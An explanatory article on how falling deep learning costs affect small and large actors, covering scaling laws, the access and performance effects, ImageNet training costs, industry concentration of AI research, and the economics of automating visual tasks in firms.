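# Cheaper deep learning and hardware advantage: who gains when costs fall

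## How falling costs help both small and large users of deep learning

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In a network that recognises pictures, the first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Chatbots, image generators and translation software all use deep learning.

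The cost of achieving a given result in deep learning has fallen steeply for more than a decade. Cheaper methods let people who could not afford the technology before start using it, and they let a company with a hundred thousand chips build a better model than it could have built the year before. The relative size of these two effects matters for competition. It also matters for safety, because a model's dangerous uses spread along with its useful ones.

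### Training, inference and compute

A new network has arbitrary weights and gives useless answers. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Large models train on billions or trillions of examples. Inference is the use of the finished model to compute an output from an input. Training and inference both require compute, the computing work that chips perform. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Training at this scale uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

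More compute generally buys a better model, and researchers can measure the rate of exchange. They track the model's loss, its average prediction error, and fit a formula called a scaling law:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

In the formula L = L0 + A·C^(−α), L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. The same formula works with the amount of data or the size of the model in place of compute. L0 is the loss that remains however much compute is used. A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to the results of training runs, and α sets how fast the loss above L0 shrinks as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that α is often small in language models, so very large increases in compute produce modest reductions in loss. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above L0, and halving that part of the loss takes about a million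 times the compute.

The formula summarizes experiments. It holds over the range that has been tested, and α can change outside that range. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits which leave out the floor are much poorer and badly underestimate α. Such fits also hide the point past which extra hardware brings little improvement.

### What a deep learning project pays for

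Chips are usually the biggest expense in deep learning, though staff can come close. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the cost of developing several frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49%, including the company shares they received, and energy only 2–6%. Data also costs money because people have to collect it, clean it and often label it by hand.

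Much of the compute that AI developers pay for goes into work that never reaches a customer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three developers spent on the training runs that produced their released models. Those runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the money went to experiments, many of which lead nowhere, to generating artificial training data, and to models that were never released. A newcomer that could find out what worked would therefore avoid most of the original cost by copying only the final run.

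Running the model also costs money. The research group Epoch AI has compiled the expenses of three developers. The figures for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are based on press reports and are less precise than the others.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
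| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (included above) | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

A single answer costs almost nothing compared with a training run, but a popular model gives a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already used most of the world's AI compute, if you include services such as web search and speech recognition, which have billions of users. By contrast, the three companies in the table, which develop new models, all spent more on research and training than on serving customers.

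### Two expectations

Some researchers expect falling costs to reduce the advantage of large users and bring deep learning to organisations with modest budgets. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues from the scaling law that if each further increase in compute improves models less, the largest spenders pay more and more for small gains, while better chips and published methods help everybody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new ways of training across scattered machines also reduce the need for one giant data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the capabilities of the best models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through models that run on a personal computer.

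Others expect the gains to go to whoever has the most hardware, because large laboratories can usually use the same methods as small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that the largest cloud companies can quickly adopt even the techniques meant to free small developers from big data centres, and have far more chips to use them on. The extra gain an actor gets from applying a new technique on more hardware may be called hardware leverage. It is larger still if the technique works better at scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats as a serious possibility.

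The two camps are partly answering different questions. The first asks how long a given capability stays out of reach, and the second asks who has the best model at any moment. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) has evidence for both. It finds that compute drives most of the advance at the frontier, while efficiency gains mainly make capabilities below the frontier cheap.

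### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

Both expectations fit into one small model, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out for training costs. Money becomes a trained model in two conversions. An actor invests i dollars, and hardware price performance, written f_h, turns the dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, written f_a, then turns the operations into performance p:

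p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a directly measurable result, such as accuracy on a test or a low loss. Compute efficiency, f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i)), describes how dollars spent translate into performance. It rises when chips get cheaper and when methods improve. In one much-cited case, these two changes together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

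What follows from a rise takes two short steps to derive. Mark the later, improved versions of the functions with a prime. Then, for the same investment i,

f_a′(f_h′(i)) > f_a(f_h′(i)) > f_a(f_h(i))

The left inequality holds because better algorithms get more performance from the same number of operations. The right one holds because the same dollars now buy more operations, which improve performance. A fixed budget therefore buys a better model than before, an improvement called the performance effect.

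The improvement also reduces the spending needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose i dollars used to buy performance p*. After the improvement, i dollars buy more than p*, so if performance rises smoothly with spending, some smaller sum buys exactly p*. The same model is now cheaper and more actors can reach it, which is the access effect. On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the improvement shifts the curve. The access effect is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves, and the performance effect is the vertical distance, so neither can occur without the other.

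The idea came from research on data efficiency. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked whether methods that learn from fewer examples would expose data-rich companies to new competitors. They named both effects and concluded that the expectation of more equal competition was only partly right, because large firms may gain more from better performance. Pilz and colleagues credit this work in the 2025 version of their paper.

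The earlier paper also distinguishes two forms of efficiency gain. A gain can work like giving every actor the same extra amount of data, f(d + c), or like multiplying the data each already has, f(a·d). Suppose two actors hold 1 and 100 units of data. If each receives 100 more, they have 101 and 200, and most of the relative gap is gone. If a new method multiplies both holdings by ten, they have 10 and 1,000, and the ratio is unchanged. Tucker and colleagues suggest that transfer learning, where training on one body of data improves results on another task, takes the additive form. Cheaper chips take the multiplicative form, as do algorithms that cut the compute needed by the same factor for everyone.

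### A worked example

Suppose a university group, a mid-sized company and a leading AI developer have fixed training budgets of $10 thousand, $1 million and $100 million. A certain capability would cost $1 billion to train at today's efficiency, so none of them can afford it yet. Efficiency then rises tenfold at each step. The three right-hand columns show how much it would cost today to match the training each budget buys at that step.

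| Step | Cost of the capability | $10 thousand is worth | $1 million is worth | $100 million is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 thousand | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $100 thousand | $10 million | $1 billion (reached) |
| 2 | $10 million | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 3 | $1 million | $10 million | $1 billion (reached) | $100 billion |
| 4 | $100 thousand | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
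| 5 | $10 thousand | $1 billion (reached) | $100 billion | $10 trillion |

The largest actor, the leading developer, reaches the capability at step 1, the middle one at step 3, and the smallest, the university group, at step 5. The second column shows the access effect, and each budget column shows the performance effect. At every step, each actor has a hundred times the effective compute of the next one down, so when the university group reaches the capability, the leading developer is training with ten thousand times as much as the group.

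The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, by the figures that Pilz and colleagues use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold. At these combined rates, each tenfold step takes between one year and a little over two. The middle actor would then trail the largest by roughly two to four and a half years, and the smallest would trail it by about twice that. For a dangerous capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, this lag is the time available to prepare defences. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call it the critical period and want governments to use it.

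A constant ratio of compute does not mean a constant gap in quality, however. Put the example into the scaling law. If efficiency has risen by a factor E, an actor with budget b has the loss A·(E·b)^(−α) + L0, with b measured in the compute it would buy today. The difference between a small budget s and a large budget l is then

A·E^(−α)·(s^(−α) − l^(−α))

and this shrinks as E grows. With α = 0.05, each tenfold step takes about 11% off the gap in loss between any two of the actors. So the leader keeps its hundredfold advantage in compute for ever while its advantage in measured error dwindles towards nothing. Whether that is a victory for the small depends on what the remaining difference is worth.

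### What tilts the result

Customers pay for what a model can do, which does not depend on its loss in any simple way. A language model trained on little compute struggles to produce coherent sentences, while one trained on somewhat more can run a chatbot. A performance threshold like this favours the largest actor, which crosses it first and has the market to itself until the next actor does the same (from step 1 to step 3 in the table). Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which nobody can sell to the mass market until they are good enough. How sharp these thresholds are is disputed. Pilz and colleagues think that most are gradual, and a gradual threshold gives the leader a shorter and less complete monopoly.

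Performance ceilings, however, help others catch up with the leader, because once the leader reaches one, greater efficiency no longer improves its performance. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room for improvement. Similarly, a voice-controlled device that obeys a fixed list of commands does not improve when its software learns rare words.

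Tucker and colleagues argue that a small gain in accuracy near 100% may be worth more to a data-rich firm than a large gain at lower accuracy is to a firm with little data. They use the average number of tasks a system completes before its first error, which is p/(1 − p) if it does each task correctly with probability p. That is 99 tasks when p is 0.99 and 999 when p is 0.999. The improvement is barely visible on a chart of accuracy, but it could determine whether a bank can use the system to identify customers by their faces.

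The value of a small lead also depends on the market. In zero-sum competition, where one side gains only by beating another, a competitor with a slight edge can take most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading, lawsuits and the contest for an audience's attention as examples. A difference in error that wouldn't matter in reading postcodes could be decisive there, so the shrinking gap in the scaling law does little to help a weaker trader.

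In winner-takes-all markets, success depends on ranking first, and an improvement that everybody shares doesn't change the ranking. A leader can even keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Google, for example, built its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, which made it inconvenient to switch to an equally good rival. Size also helps in ordinary markets. If a model raises user engagement by 5%, a company with a billion users earns far more from that performance effect than one with ten thousand.

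The worked example has so far held budgets fixed, but in practice the leaders' budgets have grown quickly. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train, and its successor GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If the largest actor in the worked example triples its spending at every step and the others cannot, its lead over the middle actor grows from a hundredfold to more than 24,000-fold by step 5. The others still reach the capability at steps 3 and 5, so the access effect is unchanged.

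Secrecy reduces access to improvements, although the model assumes that every actor can use each one as soon as it exists. OpenAI published the architecture and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their internal teams can probably use earlier and at lower cost than outsiders. An unpublished technique raises f_a only for its owner until staff change jobs, details leak or somebody else has the same idea. However, a follower can learn a good deal just from knowing that something works. Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in their spending figures, since a company that copies should need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

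### Where the model is unrealistic

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, all actors have equal access to improvements, and each actor can use only the models it trains. In practice, budgets grow and some techniques stay secret, which favours the leaders. The third assumption also fails, but this helps smaller users, because companies sell access to their models over the internet and some publish the trained weights for anyone to download. This is probably the main reason capabilities reach ordinary users in under a year, when training costs alone suggest a wait of several years. The university group does not have to save up for step 5 if a richer actor gives the result away at step 2. A published model is more like the additive gain in the data example, since everybody receives the same thing whatever they had before.

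The formula also assumes that, given enough data, performance depends only on compute. But a hospital group or bank with records that nobody else holds may have an advantage in its own field that no number of chips can match. Skilled engineers are scarce too, and a large cluster is hard to use well without them. The worked example assumes that an improvement multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, but some techniques work better at scale, and these would widen the hundredfold ratio even if budgets stayed fixed.

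The model's most serious omission may be inference, since it includes only the cost of producing a trained model. Newer systems improve their answers by working through long chains of intermediate steps, so the quality of an answer now depends partly on how much compute the user has available. Even when performance has reached a ceiling, or everyone has downloaded the same published model, whoever owns more chips can run more copies and run them faster. Pilz and colleagues suggest that this could help defend against misuse, because a large company could run many copies of a model against an attacker who can run only a few. A company could also use its extra compute against a competitor.

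## Image recognition from 2012: cheaper classifiers and a more concentrated research field

ImageNet is a public collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs had to identify what a picture showed after training on about 1.28 million examples in 1,000 categories. Three researchers at the University of Toronto won in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network they trained on two graphics chips of the kind sold for video games. Training took five to six days, according to Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Deep learning then had a reputation for being too slow for large problems, and the organisers called its success an "unexpected outcome", as Ahmed and Wahed recount in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020).

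Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, which almost any computer science department could have afforded. The largest training runs today use more than 200 million times as much. Over the following decade, beating the latest record became very expensive, even as matching AlexNet became very cheap.

### The cost of matching an old result

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares how much compute newer networks need to do as well as AlexNet. Using mostly free example code for published designs, Hernandez and Brown trained each network until it reached AlexNet's 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the program's five best guesses. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. EfficientNet-b0,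 a design from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes and half as much compute per pass. From 2012 to 2019, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

Several inventions contributed to the gain, including batch normalisation, which keeps the signals between layers at a steady scale, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Part of the gain came from choosing the right network size. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a larger network, ResNet-50, to match AlexNet's modest accuracy, it became 2.1 times as efficient.

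The figure of 44 is less certain than it looks. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would be 30-fold. The researchers who calculated the figure also added a smoother training schedule, which often improved the newer networks' results by two to four times. The figure covers only the final training run, so it leaves out failed trials and the automated search that produced EfficientNet. On the other hand, it omits savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. It also excludes any efficiency gain from AlexNet itself, though earlier methods might have needed vastly more compute to match its accuracy.

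Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took a different route. They fitted a formula to the published results of 124 ImageNet models, with accuracy P depending on an effective compute budget C and an effective data budget D:

P ≈ σ(C) · σ(D)

C = a₁ + a_year · (year − 2012) + a_compute · ln(compute)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and D has the same form as C with the number of images in place of compute. A later year and more compute both raise C, so a later year can make up for less compute, at a rate set by the two coefficients. The compute needed for a given C halves every ln 2 · a_compute / a_year years. With estimates of 0.154 for a_compute and 0.159 for a_year, the halving time is about eight months, and the average over many resampled versions of the data is nine months.

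The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the study does not contradict Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Part of the difference comes from the choice of accuracy target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's own model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on the first guess and 0.7 months for 88%, because early methods could barely reach 88% with any amount of compute. The formula also counts everything that improved over time as algorithmic progress, and it assumes a constant pace, which Erdil and Besiroglu say they have too little data to test.

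Neither study measures cost in money. For that, most writers use a series that starts with DAWNBench, a contest Stanford researchers opened in November 2017. Entrants competed on the time and cost of training an ImageNet classifier on rented cloud hardware. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) gives the target as 93% top-5 accuracy, which is much easier to reach than 93% on the first guess. The much-cited fall in training cost between 2017 and 2021 was from $1,112.60 to $4.59, according to the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). That is a 242-fold fall, although the report gives the figure as 223.

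Most of that fall happened between 2017 and 2018, when the price dropped about 88-fold. The overview of the same edition, Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022), puts the decline since 2018 at 63.6%, which implies a 2018 price of about $12.60. Hernandez and Brown cite the same figure from the contest. From 2018 to 2021 the price fell less than threefold, halving roughly every 25 months, about the pace at which chips alone were improving.

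The price dropped suddenly just as a contest began to reward cheap training, so the drop probably had more to do with how wasteful ordinary training had been than with the speed of invention. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to reach this accuracy fell only tenfold over four years, and they attribute the rest of the price fall to better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. Operation counts are also a poor guide to cost. When Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, rewrote the layers of ResNet-50 to need far fewer operations, the network ran more slowly, because moving data in and out of memory took most of the time.

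The $4.59 also covers only one successful run by expert engineers using a free, labelled dataset. It excludes their salaries, their earlier attempts and the cost of deploying a classifier in a business. Even so, by 2021 a student could afford a result that no laboratory could achieve ten years earlier.

### The cost of a new record

To publish, researchers usually have to beat the current best result rather than match an older one. In a paper first released in 2020 and updated in 2022, Thompson and colleagues argue that this gets steeply more expensive.

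Deep learning works best when a network has more adjustable weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow with the number of examples, n. Training compute depends on the number of weights times the number of examples, so it grows at least as n². In statistical theory, typical error falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. The theoretical minimum is therefore 4² = 16 times the compute to halve the error.

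The real figure was much worse. Across 80 ImageNet models, Thompson and colleagues fitted

log(1/error) = α + β · log(compute)

and found β of about 0.08. Compute therefore rose as roughly the twelfth power of 1/error, and halving the error took more than 5,000 times as much compute, with a 95% interval from about 1,500 to 17,500. Better algorithms did not change the picture. When the authors added the calendar year to the fit, three years of progress in methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or a halving about every 11 months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. But with methods held fixed, the price of lower error was even steeper.

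The hardware behind the leading models grew accordingly, in the same few years that a five-dollar classifier became available to the public. ResNeXt-101, in 2017, trained on eight graphics chips for over ten days. In 2020 a Google system called Meta Pseudo Labels used 2,048 cores of the company's own AI chips for 11 days. In MLPerf, an industry contest for training speed, the average entrant used 337 chips by the end of 2021 and the average winning system used 1,785. The Stanford AI Index calculates that this gap was nine times as wide as in 2018.

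In 2022 the best ImageNet model got 9% of first guesses wrong. Thompson and colleagues also extrapolated that reaching 5% would take about 10^26 FLOP and a billion dollars, and that reaching 1% would take 10^33 FLOP and ten quadrillion dollars. They did not expect anyone to spend such sums, and argued that progress would stall unless methods became far more efficient.

This was too pessimistic about what companies would pay. Developers have probably since paid for training runs as large as the 5% target would need, but they used them for language models, which promised far more revenue than a slightly better photograph classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues repeat a bolder extrapolation that was further off, in which the largest training run of 2026 would cost more than the entire output of the United States economy. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026, for all purposes, come to about 0.2%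 of US output in 2021. Spending on training runs roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, but the forecast required even faster growth.

The estimates for very low error are unreliable. A version of the fit in which compute grows exponentially describes the past almost as well, but it puts the 5% target at 10^30 FLOP, ten thousand times higher. Neither version allows for a minimum error rate. If some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous, no amount of spending will reduce error to 1%. The slope still holds over the range that researchers covered, and it is enough to explain why a laboratory with two graphics chips could set the record in 2012 but not in 2020.

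### Who publishes in AI

Ahmed and Wahed looked for the consequences in the research literature. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019 and classified the authors' employers. Ten of the conferences dealt with AI. The other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning had hardly affected.

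The authors treated the 2012 contest as an unexpected shock. For each AI conference, they combined data from the 47 other conferences into an artificial one whose history before 2012 matched that of the real one. They estimated the effect of deep learning as the gap between the two after 2012. The estimates below are in papers per conference per year, next to each group's average across all the conferences.

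| Group | Change after 2012 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 | 23 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | 67 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | 35 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | 32 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | 20 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | 22 |

The losses are relative to the twin, so a university in the lower groups may have published more than before but still fallen behind the growth of the field. Large firms outside the technology industry showed no effect. The method also found no effect in two checks where none was expected, one using software engineering and the other an imaginary shock in 2009. The results held up with different university rankings and ways of counting authors. The authors acknowledge one remaining weakness, which is that a firm moving its researchers from another subject into AI lowers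 the comparison group and makes the effect look larger.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) identifies which of 650 notable machine learning models were in the top quarter for training compute at the time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these high-compute models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while teams purely from industry built 81% in 2022. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, papers with industry authors in 2021 reported hardware five times as powerful as that in other papers, and about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

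This study selects models by their compute, so its headline figure mostly reflects the hardware gap. It shows who trains the biggest models but doesn't measure who has the best ideas. A separate analysis of 1.2 million publications comes closer to measuring an effect on research. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in a topic's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

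### Hardware, talent or data

Ahmed and Wahed show fairly convincingly that AI research changed after 2012 in a way that the rest of computer science did not. Their evidence on why it changed is weaker, because several resources became more valuable at the same time. Deep learning needed graphics chips, large datasets, and people who knew how to make the networks work, a skill that textbooks did not yet teach well.

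To isolate the effect of compute, the study took OpenAI's estimate of the compute used to train the best-known model of each year and tested whether firms published more at AI conferences as it rose. For each standard deviation increase in compute, firms published about 29 more papers per conference, compared with four more for the top 50 universities. But the compute measure has only one value per year for the entire field, so the test could not separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that rose over the same years, possibly including AI researchers' salaries or the size of company datasets.

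At one large conference, abstracts from technology firms mentioned graphics chips and deep networks more often, while those from lower-ranked universities said more about older methods and computational cost. A shortage of hardware could explain this difference, but so could difficulty hiring deep learning specialists. Firms recruited 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

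The success of the top universities suggests that hardware was not the only thing that mattered. They had far less compute than Google or Microsoft, yet they gained almost as many papers as the large technology firms. Much of that gain came from joint work. After 2012, firms added about eight papers a year per conference on their own and 41 with universities, including 26 with the top 50 and only four with those ranked 301–500. If only hardware had mattered, firms would have had little reason to share credit. Ahmed and Wahed suggest a trade in which firms provided hardware and private data and universities provided scientists, which would leave universities that had neither hardware nor scientists with nothing to offer.

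Data probably mattered less at first, because ImageNet was free. It became more important as record results came to depend on extra data, which the best systems on nine of the ten benchmarks in the AI Index had used by 2021. Stanford HAI thinks this favours companies with vast datasets. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that academics may also have chosen to work on other problems, because their interests are more varied and small improvements on a well-explored task may attract a company more than a scientist.

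So hardware was very likely one cause, and it worked together with talent. How much each contributed is unknown. A better test would compare universities that received a large computing cluster with similar ones that did not, but neither study does this.

### How universities adapted

Many academics turned to models that companies had already trained. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying it and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Using such models gives universities a cheap way back into the field, but only as long as companies publish them. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that purely industrial teams were about 32 percentage points less likely than academic ones to release their code. They worry most about scrutiny, since outsiders can hardly test a model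 they can't build or inspect.

Governments have tried to supply the missing hardware. The United States planned a National AI Research Resource, and Britain an AI Research Resource, to give academics shared computing power. A French public computing organisation supported the open language model BLOOM. China's government-backed laboratories get more generous help, which may be why research organisations there have trained a notable share of the large models developed outside industry.

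Public machines had not closed the gap by the end of the period these data cover. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) by an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model trained with supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest self-supervised model. Few public programmes could match what the leading companies now spend. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore advise governments to reserve public compute for work that companies neglect, such as testing large models for safety, explaining how they work, and building tools for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers. Much of that work needs enough hardware to run and examine a large model, which costs far less than training one.

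## Computer vision in firms: which visual tasks are worth automating

By 2021 the price of training a reasonably accurate image classifier had fallen to about five dollars. But a manufacturer that wants to check its products with a camera must also pay people to collect and label pictures of those products, connect the software to the production line and keep it working for years. Whether the project pays depends on how these costs compare with the wages of the people who now do the checking.

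### Pricing a replacement for human eyes

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the cost of computer vision with the cost of human labor in US businesses outside farming. They searched O*NET, a government database of the tasks in about a thousand occupations, and found 414 tasks that a computer vision system could plausibly do, such as inspecting goods for damage or looking for abnormalities in medical scans. Economists call such tasks "exposed" to the technology. For each one, the researchers estimated the cost of a system as accurate as an acceptable human worker. Since the system and the worker would deliver the same result, the firm should choose whichever costs less.

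Researchers first surveyed people who knew each job to find out how accurate the system must be. They asked for the highest error rate a worker could have before the task went to somebody else. The average answer implied a required accuracy of about 92%.

The next question is how many labelled examples it takes to get there. The model assumes fine-tuning, in which a firm takes a network that somebody else has trained on general pictures and trains it further on examples of its own work. Thompson, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*, supply the formula. For sorting pictures into categories it is

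log10(error) = −0.813 − 0.123 · log10(n) + 0.609 · RC

Here n is the number of labelled examples and RC is the difficulty of the task, from near 0 for an easy task to 1 for one as hard as ImageNet's thousand categories. With a pre-trained network, the exponent is 0.123, so halving the error takes about 280 times as many examples. With a network trained from scratch, it is 0.070, and halving the error takes about 20,000 times as many. Free pre-trained networks therefore save firms a great deal, but high accuracy remains expensive.

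The formula is based on limited evidence, just 48 results from an earlier experiment and eight projects by IBM clients. On six further client projects, its predictions were within four percentage points five times and far too optimistic once. But even an error of a few points can greatly change the estimate of how much data a task needs. One system at Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, reached 1% error with 61,000 images, where the formula predicted 4%. According to the formula, reaching 1% should have taken tens of thousands of times as many images. For easy tasks that need high accuracy, the model's estimate of data costs may therefore be much too high.

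The total cost over a system's five-year life is

E + D + T + Σ [ (M + D′) / 1.05^t + (R + T′) / (1.05 × 1.22)^t ], for t = 0 to 4

E, D and T are the initial costs of engineering, data and training. M and R are the yearly costs of maintaining and running the system. D′ and T′ are the costs of data and compute for retraining it once a year, which is necessary because accuracy falls as products and surroundings change. The model discounts future spending by 5% a year and includes an assumed 22% yearly fall in the cost of computing.

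Engineering is the largest cost of automating a visual task in the model by Svanberg and colleagues. They took their engineering figures from one IBM project, which cost $1,765,000 for six months of development and $242,840 a year for maintenance. That comes to about $2.9 million over five years, before the firm buys any labelled images. The project forecast demand and did not involve computer vision, but the model applies its cost to every task, however simple.

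### The bakery

To show what these costs mean for a small business, Svanberg and colleagues imagine a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Bakers look over their ingredients to make sure nothing has spoiled, and O*NET data imply that checking food quality makes up about 6% of the job. A camera that did all the checking would save

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

or about $65,000 over five years after discounting. The engineering alone costs 44 times as much.

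Running the system would cost very little. At the study's prices, an hour of chip time costs about $0.40, enough for some 50 million judgments. Even if the bakery paid for one chip hour for every hour of human checking, it would spend about $240 a year. The obstacle is the fixed cost of engineering, and on these figures a company would need about 220 bakers to recover it. The minimum viable scale is the size at which the machine and the workers cost the same.

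The study found that, across the economy, firms could profitably automate exposed vision tasks that account for 23% of the pay going to all such tasks. Exposed vision tasks account for only 1.6% of all pay in the businesses studied, so those worth automating account for about 0.4%. While 36% of jobs include at least one exposed task, only 8% include one worth automating.

Nearly all the vision tasks that are profitable to automate are in very large firms. The median employee works for a firm with 500 to 749 staff, where almost none of the vision work is worth automating. A firm of 5,000, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Actual AI adoption is also concentrated in larger firms. In a survey the researchers cite, fewer than 6% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 18% of workers.

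The 23% estimate is rough because about 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, and the cost formula has no data in that range. The study also counts only savings on wages, so it leaves out new products and systems that help workers without replacing them. Doubling the value of what the system produces would raise the estimate to 30%.

### Why the last points of accuracy cost so much

A firm can build a system that is less accurate than a person and leave the remaining work to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the first paper's, models this option by letting each firm choose how accurate a system to build.

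The study surveyed 3,778 people about typical error rates in their jobs. It also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to break each task into separate visual judgments, count the possible answers to each and estimate how much of the task depends on sight. Five researchers checked the results. A truck driver's vehicle inspection, for example, became about 20 yes-or-no checks, and the study assumes each check needs its own trained model.

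To measure the price of accuracy, the team fine-tuned an image-recognition network called Swin Transformer in 80 different settings, with between 2 and 500 categories, between 13 and 1,300 examples per category, and four model sizes. They fitted the results with a scaling law that has three inputs:

loss = e^k · (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

D is the number of examples, T is the number of training steps, and M is the size of the model. The other letters are fitted constants. Each fraction shrinks more and more slowly as its input grows, and increasing one input doesn't shrink the other two fractions.

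The next step is to convert the AI system's loss into hours of work. Li and colleagues treat a visual task as the removal of uncertainty, which they measure as entropy. With ten equally likely answers, the initial uncertainty is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If an acceptable worker reduces it to 0.2 and the AI system reduces it to 0.6, the system does (2.3 − 0.6) / (2.3 − 0.2), or 81%, of the work, and a person does the rest.

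This conversion has some support from psychology experiments, which show that the time people take to choose rises in proportion to the uncertainty they face. But it is a bold assumption, because a worker given a shortlist of likely answers may still have to study the whole picture. The paper also cites an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate.

The table compares a small training set-up with a medium one that has four times as many examples, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large. Training compute therefore rises a hundredfold.

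| Task | Work replaced, small set-up | Work replaced, medium set-up | Effect of 1% more of every input, small | Effect of 1% more of every input, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 80.4% | 91.1% | +0.10% | +0.04% |
| 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% | +0.85% | +0.16% |

Using a hundred times as much compute automates only another 11% of the work in the simple task. It automates far more of the work in the harder task, but the returns to added compute also fall steeply there.

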